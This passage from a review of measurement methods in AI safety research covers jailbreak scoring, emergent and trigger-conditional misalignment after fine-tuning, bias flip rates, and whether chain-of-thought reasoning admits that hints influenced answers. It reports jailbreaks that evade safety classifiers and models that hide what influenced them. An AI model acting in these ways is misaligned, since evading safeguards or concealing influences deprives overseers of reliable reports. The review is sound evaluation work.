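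Refusals score zero and stay in the average, so the average equals the share of requests answered times the average quality of those answers. An attack that gets perfect answers to 40% of requests scores 0.4, and so does one that gets answers of quality 0.4 to all of them. Like accuracy over all questions, the score measures what an attack yields in total but doesn't show whether a low score comes from refusals or poor answers.

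The automatic score developed by Souly and colleagues was much more accurate than counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their score overestimated it by 0.012.

They also ran two experiments to separate how well a model can answer from how often it refuses. In one, they sent Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, forbidden requests modified with 37 jailbreaks. In the other, they sent GPT-4o harmless exam questions modified with the same jailbreaks. Refusals were unlikely in both experiments, so differences in score should reflect the quality of the answers. Jailbreaks that drew more responses from safety-trained models tended to lower the scores in both experiments.

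Part of that relationship may be an artefact of how Souly and colleagues measured willingness. They searched for refusal phrases, so an attack that turns responses into gibberish would appear to increase willingness while lowering quality. Each attack's drop in exam accuracy is still evidence of damage, but the correlation across attacks is weaker evidence that getting past refusals causes that damage.

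The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for PAIR, which had one of the highest StrongREJECT scores but a very high jailbreak tax in mathematics. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, since an attack that rewrites a request can ruin a math problem more easily than an open question. But StrongREJECT also does not check whether a convincing answer is correct.

### Convincing answers and correct ones

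*Deep Ignorance* (2025) addresses this problem with a later version of the score, which has the judge rate how correct a response is instead of how convincing. The lowest mark is for instructions that would almost certainly fail. This change helps only if the judge knows the right answer. The rubric in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* instead keeps the original question and includes an instruction for the judge to err towards higher marks.

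*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAV, a method that instead checks each step of a response by searching the web, then checks whether the steps are in a workable order. In a test on 154 responses from models that gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing, StrongREJECT counted 95.5% as successful jailbreaks and SEAV counted 42.2%. Nobody verified that every response was wrong, so these are not exact error rates. SEAV's figure fell to 18.2% with a different judge model and search service.

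On 262 ordinary responses with human labels, StrongREJECT was 92.0% accurate and SEAV was 91.6% accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two datasets. StrongREJECT seems to be weak at judging fluent, detailed falsehoods, and a test set with few of them won't reveal this.

Wu and colleagues then rechecked responses that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successes. SEAV rejected 22% to 51% of them on three benchmarks and none on the fourth. These percentages apply only to responses with several ordered steps. Because the recheck excluded responses first labelled as failures, it could only lower the number of successes.

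Other proposals distinguish between kinds of failure. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts responses into categories by comparing them with a reference answer, which separates refusals from incorrect answers. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes work by Cai and colleagues that separately scores whether the safeguard failed, whether the response had enough substance to be useful, and whether it was accurate. Separate scores are preferable because the importance of accuracy depends on the request. Wu and colleagues note that for some requests, such as those for routes to a chemical weapon, any attempt to help is a safety failure, even if the answer is wrong.

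### Smaller losses in stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not have lower jailbreak taxes, but in more recent tests of Claude models, the more capable model lost less accuracy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions. The average relative loss in accuracy was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Much of the difference arises because most of the attacks disguise the text with a code, which weaker models often fail to decode.

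Zhu and colleagues compute accuracy over the whole benchmark both with and without an attack, so the figures don't have the asymmetry described above. For each attack and benchmark, they report the best score from ten prompt wordings, and also choose the best wording for the baseline. Choosing the best wording imitates an attacker who tunes the prompt, but some of the best scores will be partly luck.

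The published accuracies show that the 7.7% depends heavily on one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 without an attack | Average under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |

CloningScenarios contributes nearly two-thirds of the average loss. Its baseline scores are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions. Without it, the average loss would be 3.5%.

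An average over 28 attacks is also a poor guide to the accuracy available to an attacker who can choose among them. Most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current safety classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful exchanges. The attack that evaded the classifiers most reliably reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on 25 harmful requests and accuracy on the harmless benchmarks, so multiplying the two rates would not give the share of harmful requests that receive a correct answer.

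Losses may be larger on long tasks. A preliminary test tried nine attacks on a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse, using multi-step biology research tasks. The model's average score fell from 58.6% to about 35%, a relative drop of 40%. Zhu and colleagues adapted the attacks to these tasks only roughly, and expect that a more skilled attacker might lose less.

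## Fine-tuning that changes which responses are counted

Fine-tuning can change how often a model answers, how much it writes and whether its text is coherent. A percentage computed only over answers, or only over coherent answers, then covers different responses before and after training. Similarly, accuracy given success covers only the questions on which a jailbreak worked. Studies of social bias and of a failure called emergent misalignment show how much this can matter.

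### The answer rate and the stereotyped share

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a plainer style. The original model's typical response was a bulleted text of at least 1,329 characters. After training on 519 restyled examples, the median length fell to 152 characters.

The training wasn't meant to affect bias, but Han also tested the model on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of questions about social groups. In 8,139 of the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the text might describe two people without saying which one stole something, and the question asks who did. The correct response is "unknown", and naming either person fits a stereotype or goes against one.

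Let $A$ be the share of these questions that the model answers, and $L$ the share of its answers that fit the stereotype. A user's overall exposure to stereotyped answers is then $S=A\times L$. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, adding and subtracting $A_1L_0$ gives

$$\Delta S=A_1L_1-A_0L_0=(A_1L_0-A_0L_0)+(A_1L_1-A_1L_0)=L_0\,\Delta A+A_1\,\Delta L.$$

The term $L_0\,\Delta A$ is the change from answering more or fewer questions, and $A_1\,\Delta L$ is the change from a different mix of answers.

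In the first of three training runs, exposure rose by 1.241 percentage points, from 16.02% to 17.26%, and 93% of the increase came from the model answering more often. The answer rate rose by 1.339 points, from 18.59% to 19.93%. Because 86.19% of answers fitted the stereotype before training, this added 0.8619 × 1.339, or 1.154 points, to exposure. The share of answers that fitted the stereotype rose by about 0.44 points, which added 0.1993 × 0.44, or 0.087 points.

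The equation holds for any two models, so the finding is the size of the two terms. Across 17 comparisons between a trained model and the untouched one, the answer-rate term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points, while the mix term stayed between 0 and 0.45. The answer-rate term's share of the total is a less reliable measure. In one control run, where exposure rose by only 0.061 points, that share was −17%.

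The split also depends on the choice of weights. An equally valid version is $\Delta S=L_1\,\Delta A+A_0\,\Delta L$, which weights the change in mix by the old answer rate. The choice matters little when the answer rate barely changes, but a later stage of safety training cut that rate from about 19% to 7%. For that stage, the published rates imply a mix term of slightly over one percentage point with the old answer rate and under half a point with the new one. The answer-rate term is far larger in both cases.

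The baseline matters more for the style training. Compared with the untouched model, the three runs raised the answer rate by an average of 0.82 points, and only one run's change was clearly different from zero once Han allowed for questions that share the same wording. Han also trained control models on the same prompts with the original, unstyled responses. Their answer rate fell by an average of 1.53 points, so the style-trained models' rate was 2.34 points higher than the controls', a difference clearly above zero. The 2.34-point difference measures the effect of the restyled text, while the 0.82-point increase measures the effect of the whole fine-tuning procedure.

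### Fewer stereotyped answers but a larger share

The safety training started from a style-trained model and taught it to prefer better responses to socially loaded questions. Han published the outcome for every ambiguous question before and after this training.

| Before safety training | "Unknown" after | Stereotyped after | Against stereotype after | Unreadable after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
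| **"Unknown"** | 6,421 | 11 | 0 | 87 | 6,519 |
| **Stereotyped** | 827 | 517 | 10 | 43 | 1,397 |
| **Against stereotype** | 168 | 7 | 30 | 18 | 223 |
| **Total** | 7,416 | 535 | 40 | 148 | 8,139 |

Stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, or from 17.2% to 6.6% of all questions. But their share of the answers given rose from 86.2% (1,397 of 1,620) to 93.0% (535 of 575). A reader shown only this share would conclude that safety training had made the model more biased.

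The share rose because the model switched to "unknown" more often when its original answer had gone against the stereotype (75% of those questions) than when it had been stereotyped (59%). New stereotyped answers contributed little, making up 18 of the final 535. Han stresses the 11 that replaced an "unknown", and the other 7 replaced an answer against the stereotype.

The model answered 564 of the questions both before and after the safety training. On those questions, the stereotyped share fell slightly, from 93.4% to 92.9%. This comparison holds the questions constant, but the subset depends on which questions the model still answered after training. The comparison can't show what the model would choose on the questions it now declines, so Han makes no claim about the model's underlying preferences.

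The 148 unreadable responses barely affect the result. Han read their original text and found that 42 had chosen a person, 34 of them in line with the stereotype. Including these 42 raises exposure after safety training to 7.0% and lowers the stereotyped share to 92.2%.

Exposure is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but it isn't enough on its own. A model that always replied "unknown" would have zero exposure and an undefined stereotyped share. Han therefore also measured accuracy on questions whose text does contain the answer. It was 89.8% before the safety training and 88.6% after, so the model had not simply stopped answering.

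A percentage calculated only from answers also becomes very imprecise when a model rarely answers. On an English version of the benchmark, the untouched model already said "unknown" to 95.6% of ambiguous questions. Only 46 to 68 answers remained for each model, too few to detect a difference of less than about 25 percentage points in the stereotyped share.

### Assigned and observed length

Han also tested whether the models include, unprompted, the warnings that Korean industry rules call for when someone sells investments, such as that customers may lose their money. The rules called for at least one warning in responses to 40 of the 48 test prompts, which gave 456 response-warning pairs per model. Two text-matching programs checked each pair. The strict program found the warning in 27.6% of pairs for the untouched model and 6.1% for the style-trained one, while the looser program found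 it in 36.4% and 14.0%. The gap is about 22 percentage points with either program, but the relative reduction is 78% with the strict program and 61% with the looser one.

Response length was the obvious possible explanation, since shorter responses leave out more. Han first used a regression to compare the models at equal response length, but the difference reversed, and the style training appeared to have made warnings more likely.

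Han rejected that result because the training had shortened the responses. Comparing responses of equal length therefore matches the original model's unusually short responses with the trained model's ordinary ones, and the two sets may answer different kinds of request. This can reverse an effect, as the following invented example shows.

| | Untouched model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simple requests | 100 short answers, 10 warnings | 100 short answers, 5 warnings |
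| 100 risky requests | 100 long answers, 50 warnings | 100 short answers, 25 warnings |
| Warnings in all answers | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Warnings in short answers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The trained model gives half as many warnings on both kinds of request, yet it looks better among short answers.

Han then assigned the response length instead of observing it, instructing each model to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters on a larger set of 192 prompts. Han grouped the results by the length requested, even when a model missed it, for the same reason that drug trials compare patients by the treatment they were assigned. These are the differences between the style-trained and the untouched model, in percentage points.

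| Requested length | Loose program | Strict program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

The gap of about 22 points shrinks to between 3 and 5 points at the two longer lengths, and at the two shorter ones Han could not distinguish it from zero. The 22-point gap still applies to users who don't specify a length, while the smaller gap applies to those who do.

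Han concludes that a difference in length is enough to reproduce most of the gap, but not that it caused the original gap. Short answers can still include warnings. Another model, which Han had trained to include them, beat the untouched model by 60 to 82 points at every requested length. When asked for 800 characters, it wrote a median of 620 characters, compared with 1,062 for the untouched model. One weakness is that Han's records for the disclosure tests don't confirm which model produced which responses.

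### Emergent misalignment and the coherence filter

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it give harmful answers on many other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In their test, which most later studies reuse, the model answers open-ended questions such as how to make a quick buck. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

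The coherence requirement keeps damage to the model's fluency from looking like misalignment. Nadaf (2026) explains in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score because gibberish doesn't decline to endorse harm.

Incoherent answers therefore never count as misaligned, but researchers differ on whether to keep them in the denominator. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to compare the two conventions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular tastes in art and music and one of factual answers involving excrement. They collected 150 answers to each of eight questions, or 1,200 per model.

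| Training data | Coherent | Misaligned | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | 918 | 54 | 5.88% | 4.5% |
| Excrement | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% | 3.9% |

Gupta and colleagues report misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers. On that measure, the model trained on unpopular tastes has a misalignment rate 30% higher than the other model's. As a share of all answers, its rate is 15% higher, because it produced more incoherent text than the other model.

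The relation between the two rates has the same form as Han's $S=A\times L$, with the coherent share in place of the answer rate:

$$\frac{54}{1200}=\frac{918}{1200}\times\frac{54}{918}.$$

The 4.5% is the chance that an answer is both coherent and harmful. The 5.88% would also be the rate for a fully coherent version of the model if coherent versions of the 282 incoherent answers would have been harmful as often as the rest. Nothing in the data supports that assumption. If all 282 had been harmful when written coherently, the rate would have been 28%.

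When most responses are incoherent, the two conventions can move in opposite directions. Nadaf took an untouched Qwen2.5-14B model and added directions associated with a reckless persona to its activations. At the highest strength in the planned range, 98.1% of responses were coherent and 45.4% of all responses were misaligned. One step higher, only 4.7% were coherent. The rate over all responses fell to 5.4%, as if the model had recovered, but among coherent responses it was 87.4%. (The 5.4% is slightly above the coherent share, presumably because Nadaf averaged the two figures differently, so they can't be multiplied together.)

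Nadaf concludes that the effect never reversed and that only the number of coherent responses fell. That is plausible, since every coherent response at the highest strength was misaligned. But the 87.4% is based on a tiny, selected set of responses, perhaps from questions that draw harmful answers more easily. The steady rise from 0% to 45.4% over the planned range is safer evidence, because nearly every response there was coherent and the two conventions agree. Nadaf chose the slope over that range as the main test before running it.

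This collapse came from steering. The models Nadaf fine-tuned for the same experiments were fully coherent, so the filter did not change their rates. Other fine-tuned models are less coherent, as Gupta and colleagues' 282 incoherent answers show. A study should therefore report the share of responses that are coherent along with both rates.

Filtering by topic can matter as much as filtering by coherence. A model trained on bad financial advice that gives more bad financial advice has only learned its task, so Nadaf excludes such answers from the rate of broad misalignment. One experiment compared an ordinary fine-tuned model with one whose weights could not change along certain directions during training. With the financial answers included, the rates were 33.7% for the ordinary model and 33.3% for the restricted one. Excluding them lowered the rates to 22.6% and 20.9%, so the apparent benefit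 of the restriction grew from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

### Thresholds and judges

The cut-off of 30 is a problem because judges tend to give round scores. In one set of 2,100 responses, Nadaf's judge used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five, and gave more than four-fifths of the responses exactly 20 or 30. The result can then depend on whether a score of 30 counts as misaligned. For a model trained on legal data, Gupta and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 42.0% if it does and 26.9% if it doesn't.

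They also rescored the answers of the model trained on unpopular tastes.

| Judge and method | 30 counts as misaligned | 30 doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, probability-weighted score | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.9% | 8.0% |

The weighted method averages every score the judge might have given, weighting each by its probability, so the result rarely falls exactly on 30. This fixes the boundary problem, but the judge may still be wrong, and rates from studies with different judges remain hard to compare. Nadaf instead relies mainly on a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between a harmful and a harmless answer to the same question.

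### Dividing by the remaining headroom

Untouched models misbehave at very different rates depending on the behaviour, which makes increases hard to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rates of a behaviour before and after fine-tuning, they report

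$$\Delta=\frac{r_1-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

The denominator is the headroom, or how far the rate could still have risen. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every scored response becomes misaligned. Two invented behaviours illustrate how the choice of denominator affects the score.

| Before | After | Increase in points | Relative increase | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 | 400% | 21% |
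| 60% | 80% | 20 | 33% | 50% |

Both behaviours rise by 20 points, but the common one changes more by headroom and the rare one more in relative terms. If no bad responses became acceptable, the headroom score is the share of previously acceptable responses that turned bad. If some did, the score is net of those changes, as in the paired outcome table.

Headroom is less suitable for measuring improvements. A fall from 90% to 80% scores −100%, while entirely removing a behaviour that occurred 10% of the time scores −11%.

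The choice affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that deception rose in all eight models tested. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.425 for deception, averaged over 13 training datasets. But before fine-tuning, the models already deceived on 46% to 70% of the scored responses, so the implied rise for Gemma is between 13 and 23 percentage points. That is still a large increase, though smaller than a reader might infer from the 0.425 score. Domingues and colleagues note the high starting rates and also publish the raw differences.

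Which responses are scored also depends on the behaviour being measured. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals in the denominator when refusing is the right response, as with requests for dangerous instructions, but leave them out when checking answers against a known fact. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 factual questions and gets 10 of the other 50 wrong, an error rate of 20%. After fine-tuning, it answers all 100 and gets 25 wrong. The reported error rate rises only to 25%, although the number of wrong answers more than doubles. In the paper's results, average refusal rates moved by at most about 6 points, so leaving out refusals probably had little effect on the overall ranking of models.

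Coherence changed much more. The share of coherent responses fell by 23 points in Ministral 3 14B, which had the largest overall shift towards misalignment, and by 26.5 points in Qwen3 8B, which had a moderate shift. Domingues and colleagues exclude incoherent responses before computing the rates and acknowledge that the remaining subset may be skewed.

### Which questions, and compared with what

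Rates also depend on the questions asked. According to Nadaf, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues compared the eight-question rate with their own eight-behaviour profile for 104 fine-tuned models. The two measures correlated fairly well on the overall size of the change (a rank correlation of 0.84), but the eight-question rate could show no change when behaviour had changed. Averaged over the eight base models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but a headroom score of 0.18 for discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical eight-question rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

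The untouched model is a weak baseline for emergent misalignment because it usually scores close to zero, so almost any change looks like an effect. In Nadaf's experiment, none of the untouched model's 400 responses were misaligned, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% of responses from models trained on insecure code. The rate was 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same kind of code presented as teaching material. Compared with that control, the harmful framing had no visible effect on the responses.

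The results from unpopular tastes support the same conclusion. Training on these tastes gave 5.88%, higher than the 4.01% that Gupta and colleagues cite from another study for a model trained on explicitly misaligned code. By contrast, Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift in control models trained on the same prompts as the misaligned ones but with good answers. Controls with good answers to the same prompts test whether the bad content matters, while controls with odd but harmless data test whether any unusual training would have the same effect.

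A shift of zero may also mean that the training barely affected the model. Domingues and colleagues measured an overall shift of only 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, the model Han used. They suggest this is because their adapters (the small sets of weights that LoRA trains) left out an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers. Han's adapters included that part, and Han's training changed the model's behaviour considerably. This comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different data.

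### Low rates that rise in a trigger context

A fine-tuned model can pass the standard questions but fail on prompts that resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the standard questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

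| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | With coding format, 20% insecure code | With coding format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The rate of misaligned answers with the coding format rose with the share of insecure code in the training data, so the format alone doesn't explain it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that contained fish were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the prompt said the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

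This also complicates the comparison with teaching material, which serves as the control. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on such material became significantly misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, so the control may not be free of misalignment.

An average over all prompts can hide the problem, as it can with steering that acts only on some prompts. If 2% of users asked for the coding format, the GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code would have an overall rate of at most about 0.9%.

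The choice of prompts can also make a repair look more complete than it is. Dubiński and colleagues started with models trained only on insecure code, then trained them on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Even after all 10,000, models could still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues while looking aligned on the standard questions. A researcher who used only the standard questions would report that the extra training had removed nearly all the misalignment.

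## Hints and edited prompts compared with plain paraphrases

Some studies leave the model unchanged and make one small edit to the prompt to test whether a particular detail affects the answer. They often report the flip rate, the share of answers that change. Almost any edit changes some answers, so this rate needs a baseline, just as a steering vector's effect needs to be compared with the effects of random directions.

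### A patient's gender and a plain paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender words in 919 medical exam questions about diagnoses for which the patient's gender is irrelevant. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

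The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger rewordings flip more answers. If swapping the gender changes one token in a 58-token text, the matched paraphrase also changes one, for example "somewhat" to "fairly". When a Llama model was asked whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%.

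A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 7.4% of the exam questions after the gender swap and on 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.04). Its flip rate is half that of the smaller model, but the gap between the gender swap and the paraphrase is larger (1.4 points compared with 0.8). These gaps are too uncertain to show which model is more sensitive to gender, and the raw flip rates don't show it either.

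The tests are paired, because every prompt $p_i$ receives both the targeted edit $p_i'$ and the paraphrase $p_i''$. If $d$ measures how far an edit moves the model's answer probabilities, the test asks whether the average of

$$\Delta_i=d(p_i,p_i')-d(p_i,p_i'')$$

is above zero. Some prompts leave the model almost undecided, so that any edit can flip the answer, and the subtraction removes much of this variation. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues draw new samples of prompts from the original set and keep the two results for each prompt together.

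They then reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier study which concluded that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about care. Testing each question with four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only 5 showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase, all for colourful language, such as exclamations, in the smaller model. But the five measures describe the same responses, so the 120 tests cover only 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and the significant results come from two of them.

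Using reruns of the identical prompt as the baseline, which is weaker than using a paraphrase, would have led to a different conclusion. The edit changed the answers more than a rerun did in 14 of the 24 combinations, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than the paraphrase did.

Gender may still have an effect despite these results. A sample of 100 descriptions can miss a modest effect, and paraphrasing a medical text may slightly change its meaning, which makes the baseline harder to exceed. As a check, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller Llama model's answer flipped 87% of the time, 84 points more than with the paraphrase. This shows that the method can detect very large effects, but it is little evidence that the method can detect small ones.

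### Why flip rates miss small, consistent shifts

A flip rate doesn't measure which way answers change. Suppose a paraphrase flips 10 answers in 100, five towards treating the patient and five away from it, while describing the patient as a woman also flips 10, all away from treatment. The flip rates are equal, but only the second edit reveals a bias.

A flip rate also misses any change that leaves the top answer in place, such as a fall in its probability from 95% to 85%. Yang and colleagues found a bias of this kind in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3-32B for each person's profession, swapped the gender, and recorded the change $\Delta_i$ in the logit of "professor" minus the logit of "nurse". They then fitted

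$$\Delta_i=\beta\,d_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.49, so making the person female cut the odds of "professor" by nearly 40%. Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, or about 31 biographies.

The two results are compatible because the model was nearly certain about most of the biographies. The logit gaps had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20. If gaps were spread evenly between −25 and +25, a shift of half a unit would move only 1% of them across zero. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for the smaller Qwen3-8B was 0.3 points and no longer significant, while the shift in log-odds was still clear, at −0.55. A shift of half a unit barely changes the probability for someone the model confidently calls a professor, but it would lower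 the probability in a borderline case from 50% to about 38%.

### Influence rate and admission rate

Edited prompts can also test whether a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, is an honest account of what affected the answer. Researchers add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and look for cases where the model switches to B. They then check whether the reasoning admits that the hint played a part. This gives two rates:

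$$\text{influence rate}=\frac{\text{runs that switch to the hinted answer}}{\text{all hinted runs}},$$

$$\text{admission rate}=\frac{\text{switched runs that admit the hint's influence}}{\text{runs that switch to the hinted answer}}.$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hinted runs switch to the hinted answer, 10 of them by chance, and that 40 of those 100 include an acknowledgment of the hint's influence.

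| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 ÷ 100 | How often does a switched run admit the hint? |
| 44% | 40 ÷ 90 | How often does it do so when the hint caused the switch? |
| 4% | 40 ÷ 1,000 | In what share of all hinted runs does the model switch and admit it? |

The 44% figure is correct only if none of the 40 admissions came from the chance switches. If all 10 chance switches cited the hint, the figure would be 30 ÷ 90, or 33%.

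Some papers use a similar name for a rate with a different denominator. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, defines its acknowledgment rate as the share of all explanations that refer to the hint. If another 260 runs in the example mentioned the hint but rejected it, this rate would be 30%.

The admission rate is calculated on a subset of cases formed after the intervention, so an instruction that makes a model less dependent on hints can lower the rate. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, told Qwen3.5-9B to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The corrected admission rate fell from 22.5% to 1.9%. However, the model improved on a different measure, which compares each factor's effect on the answer with how often the explanation cites it. Their own method deletes any hint that the first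 explanation didn't mention and asks the question again. They note that it scores 100% by construction, because an unmentioned hint can no longer influence the final answer.

### Correcting for chance switches

The best-known study of this kind is a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which reported admission rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Luo and colleagues give its correction for random switching as

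$$\text{corrected rate}=\min\Big\{\frac{\text{raw admission rate}}{\alpha},\,1\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ adjusts for answers that switched by chance. In the example above, $\alpha$ would be 0.9, the share of switches that the hint caused.

The correction assumes that chance switches fall equally on the other options. On a four-option question, a model that changes its answer can move to the hinted option or to either of the other two. If 20 of the 1,000 runs move to the other two, 10 to each, then about 10 of the 100 switches to the hinted option are probably due to chance as well.

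The correction matters most when hints rarely work. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that noise and sensitivity to wording changed 1% to 5% of answers, while their hints changed roughly 10% to 30%. If a third of the chance changes land on the hinted option, those changes account for 1% to 17% of the switches. Correcting for them would raise a raw admission rate of 40% to between just over 40% and 48%.

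The assumption of an equal split fails when the hint points to the correct answer. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 hard science questions twice, both times without a hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. In a hint experiment, those 16 would look like switches caused by the hint, and reasoning that did not mention the hint would look dishonest even if the model had solved the problem itself. METR adds that a model that can rule out two of the four options would guess the right one half the time.

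Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the effect in 2026 when it repeated the Anthropic experiment on thirty models. All of them had a lower admission rate for correct hints than for incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The researchers then took the questions the models had got wrong without a hint, asked each one five times, again without a hint, and dropped any that a model ever answered correctly. This reduced the median gap to 19 points. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from models solving the question on a second attempt, although dropping the easier questions also changed which cases were compared.

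Other designs avoid most chance switches from the start. *CRoS* (2026) uses only incorrect hints and only questions that the model answers correctly without one. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, instead ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept the questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. If that share rises from 20% to 50%, about two-fifths of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, which researchers could not tell from a single pair of runs.

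### Twelve open models and two ways of judging

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hints, which included a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and a stolen answer key, always pointed to a wrong answer. A run counted as influenced if the answer changed and matched the hint. Influence rates ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%, and admission rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young describes no correction for answers that changed by chance.

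These admission rates come from a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, which classified whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It found admissions in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases. A second method, which first searched for phrases that suggest an admission and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of judge models, found admissions in 82.6%. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares the two methods case by case. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 883 cases counted as admissions only under the second method and 2 only under the first, mostly because a model can mention the professor without relying on the professor's view.

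The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest admission rate of the twelve under the phrase search (98.9%) but ranks seventh under the single judge (68.3%). Redwood Research similarly found that DeepSeek-R1's admission rate depended on the judge. The rate was much higher than Anthropic had reported when Redwood used its main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, but close to Anthropic's figure when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same responses.

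Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, separated the reasoning from the final answer that a user would see. Across 10,506 influenced cases, 87.9% mentioned the hint in the thinking text but only 32.9% did so in the answer. (These percentages add up rounded figures, so they differ slightly from the counts.)

| | Mentioned in answer | Not mentioned in answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mentioned in thinking** | 3,402 | 5,820 | 9,222 |
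| **Not mentioned in thinking** | 48 | 1,236 | 1,284 |
| **Total** | 3,450 | 7,056 | 10,506 |

In 55.4% of influenced cases, only the thinking text mentions the hint. These make up 63% of the cases whose thinking text mentions it. Someone who reads only the answers therefore misses most of the mentions.

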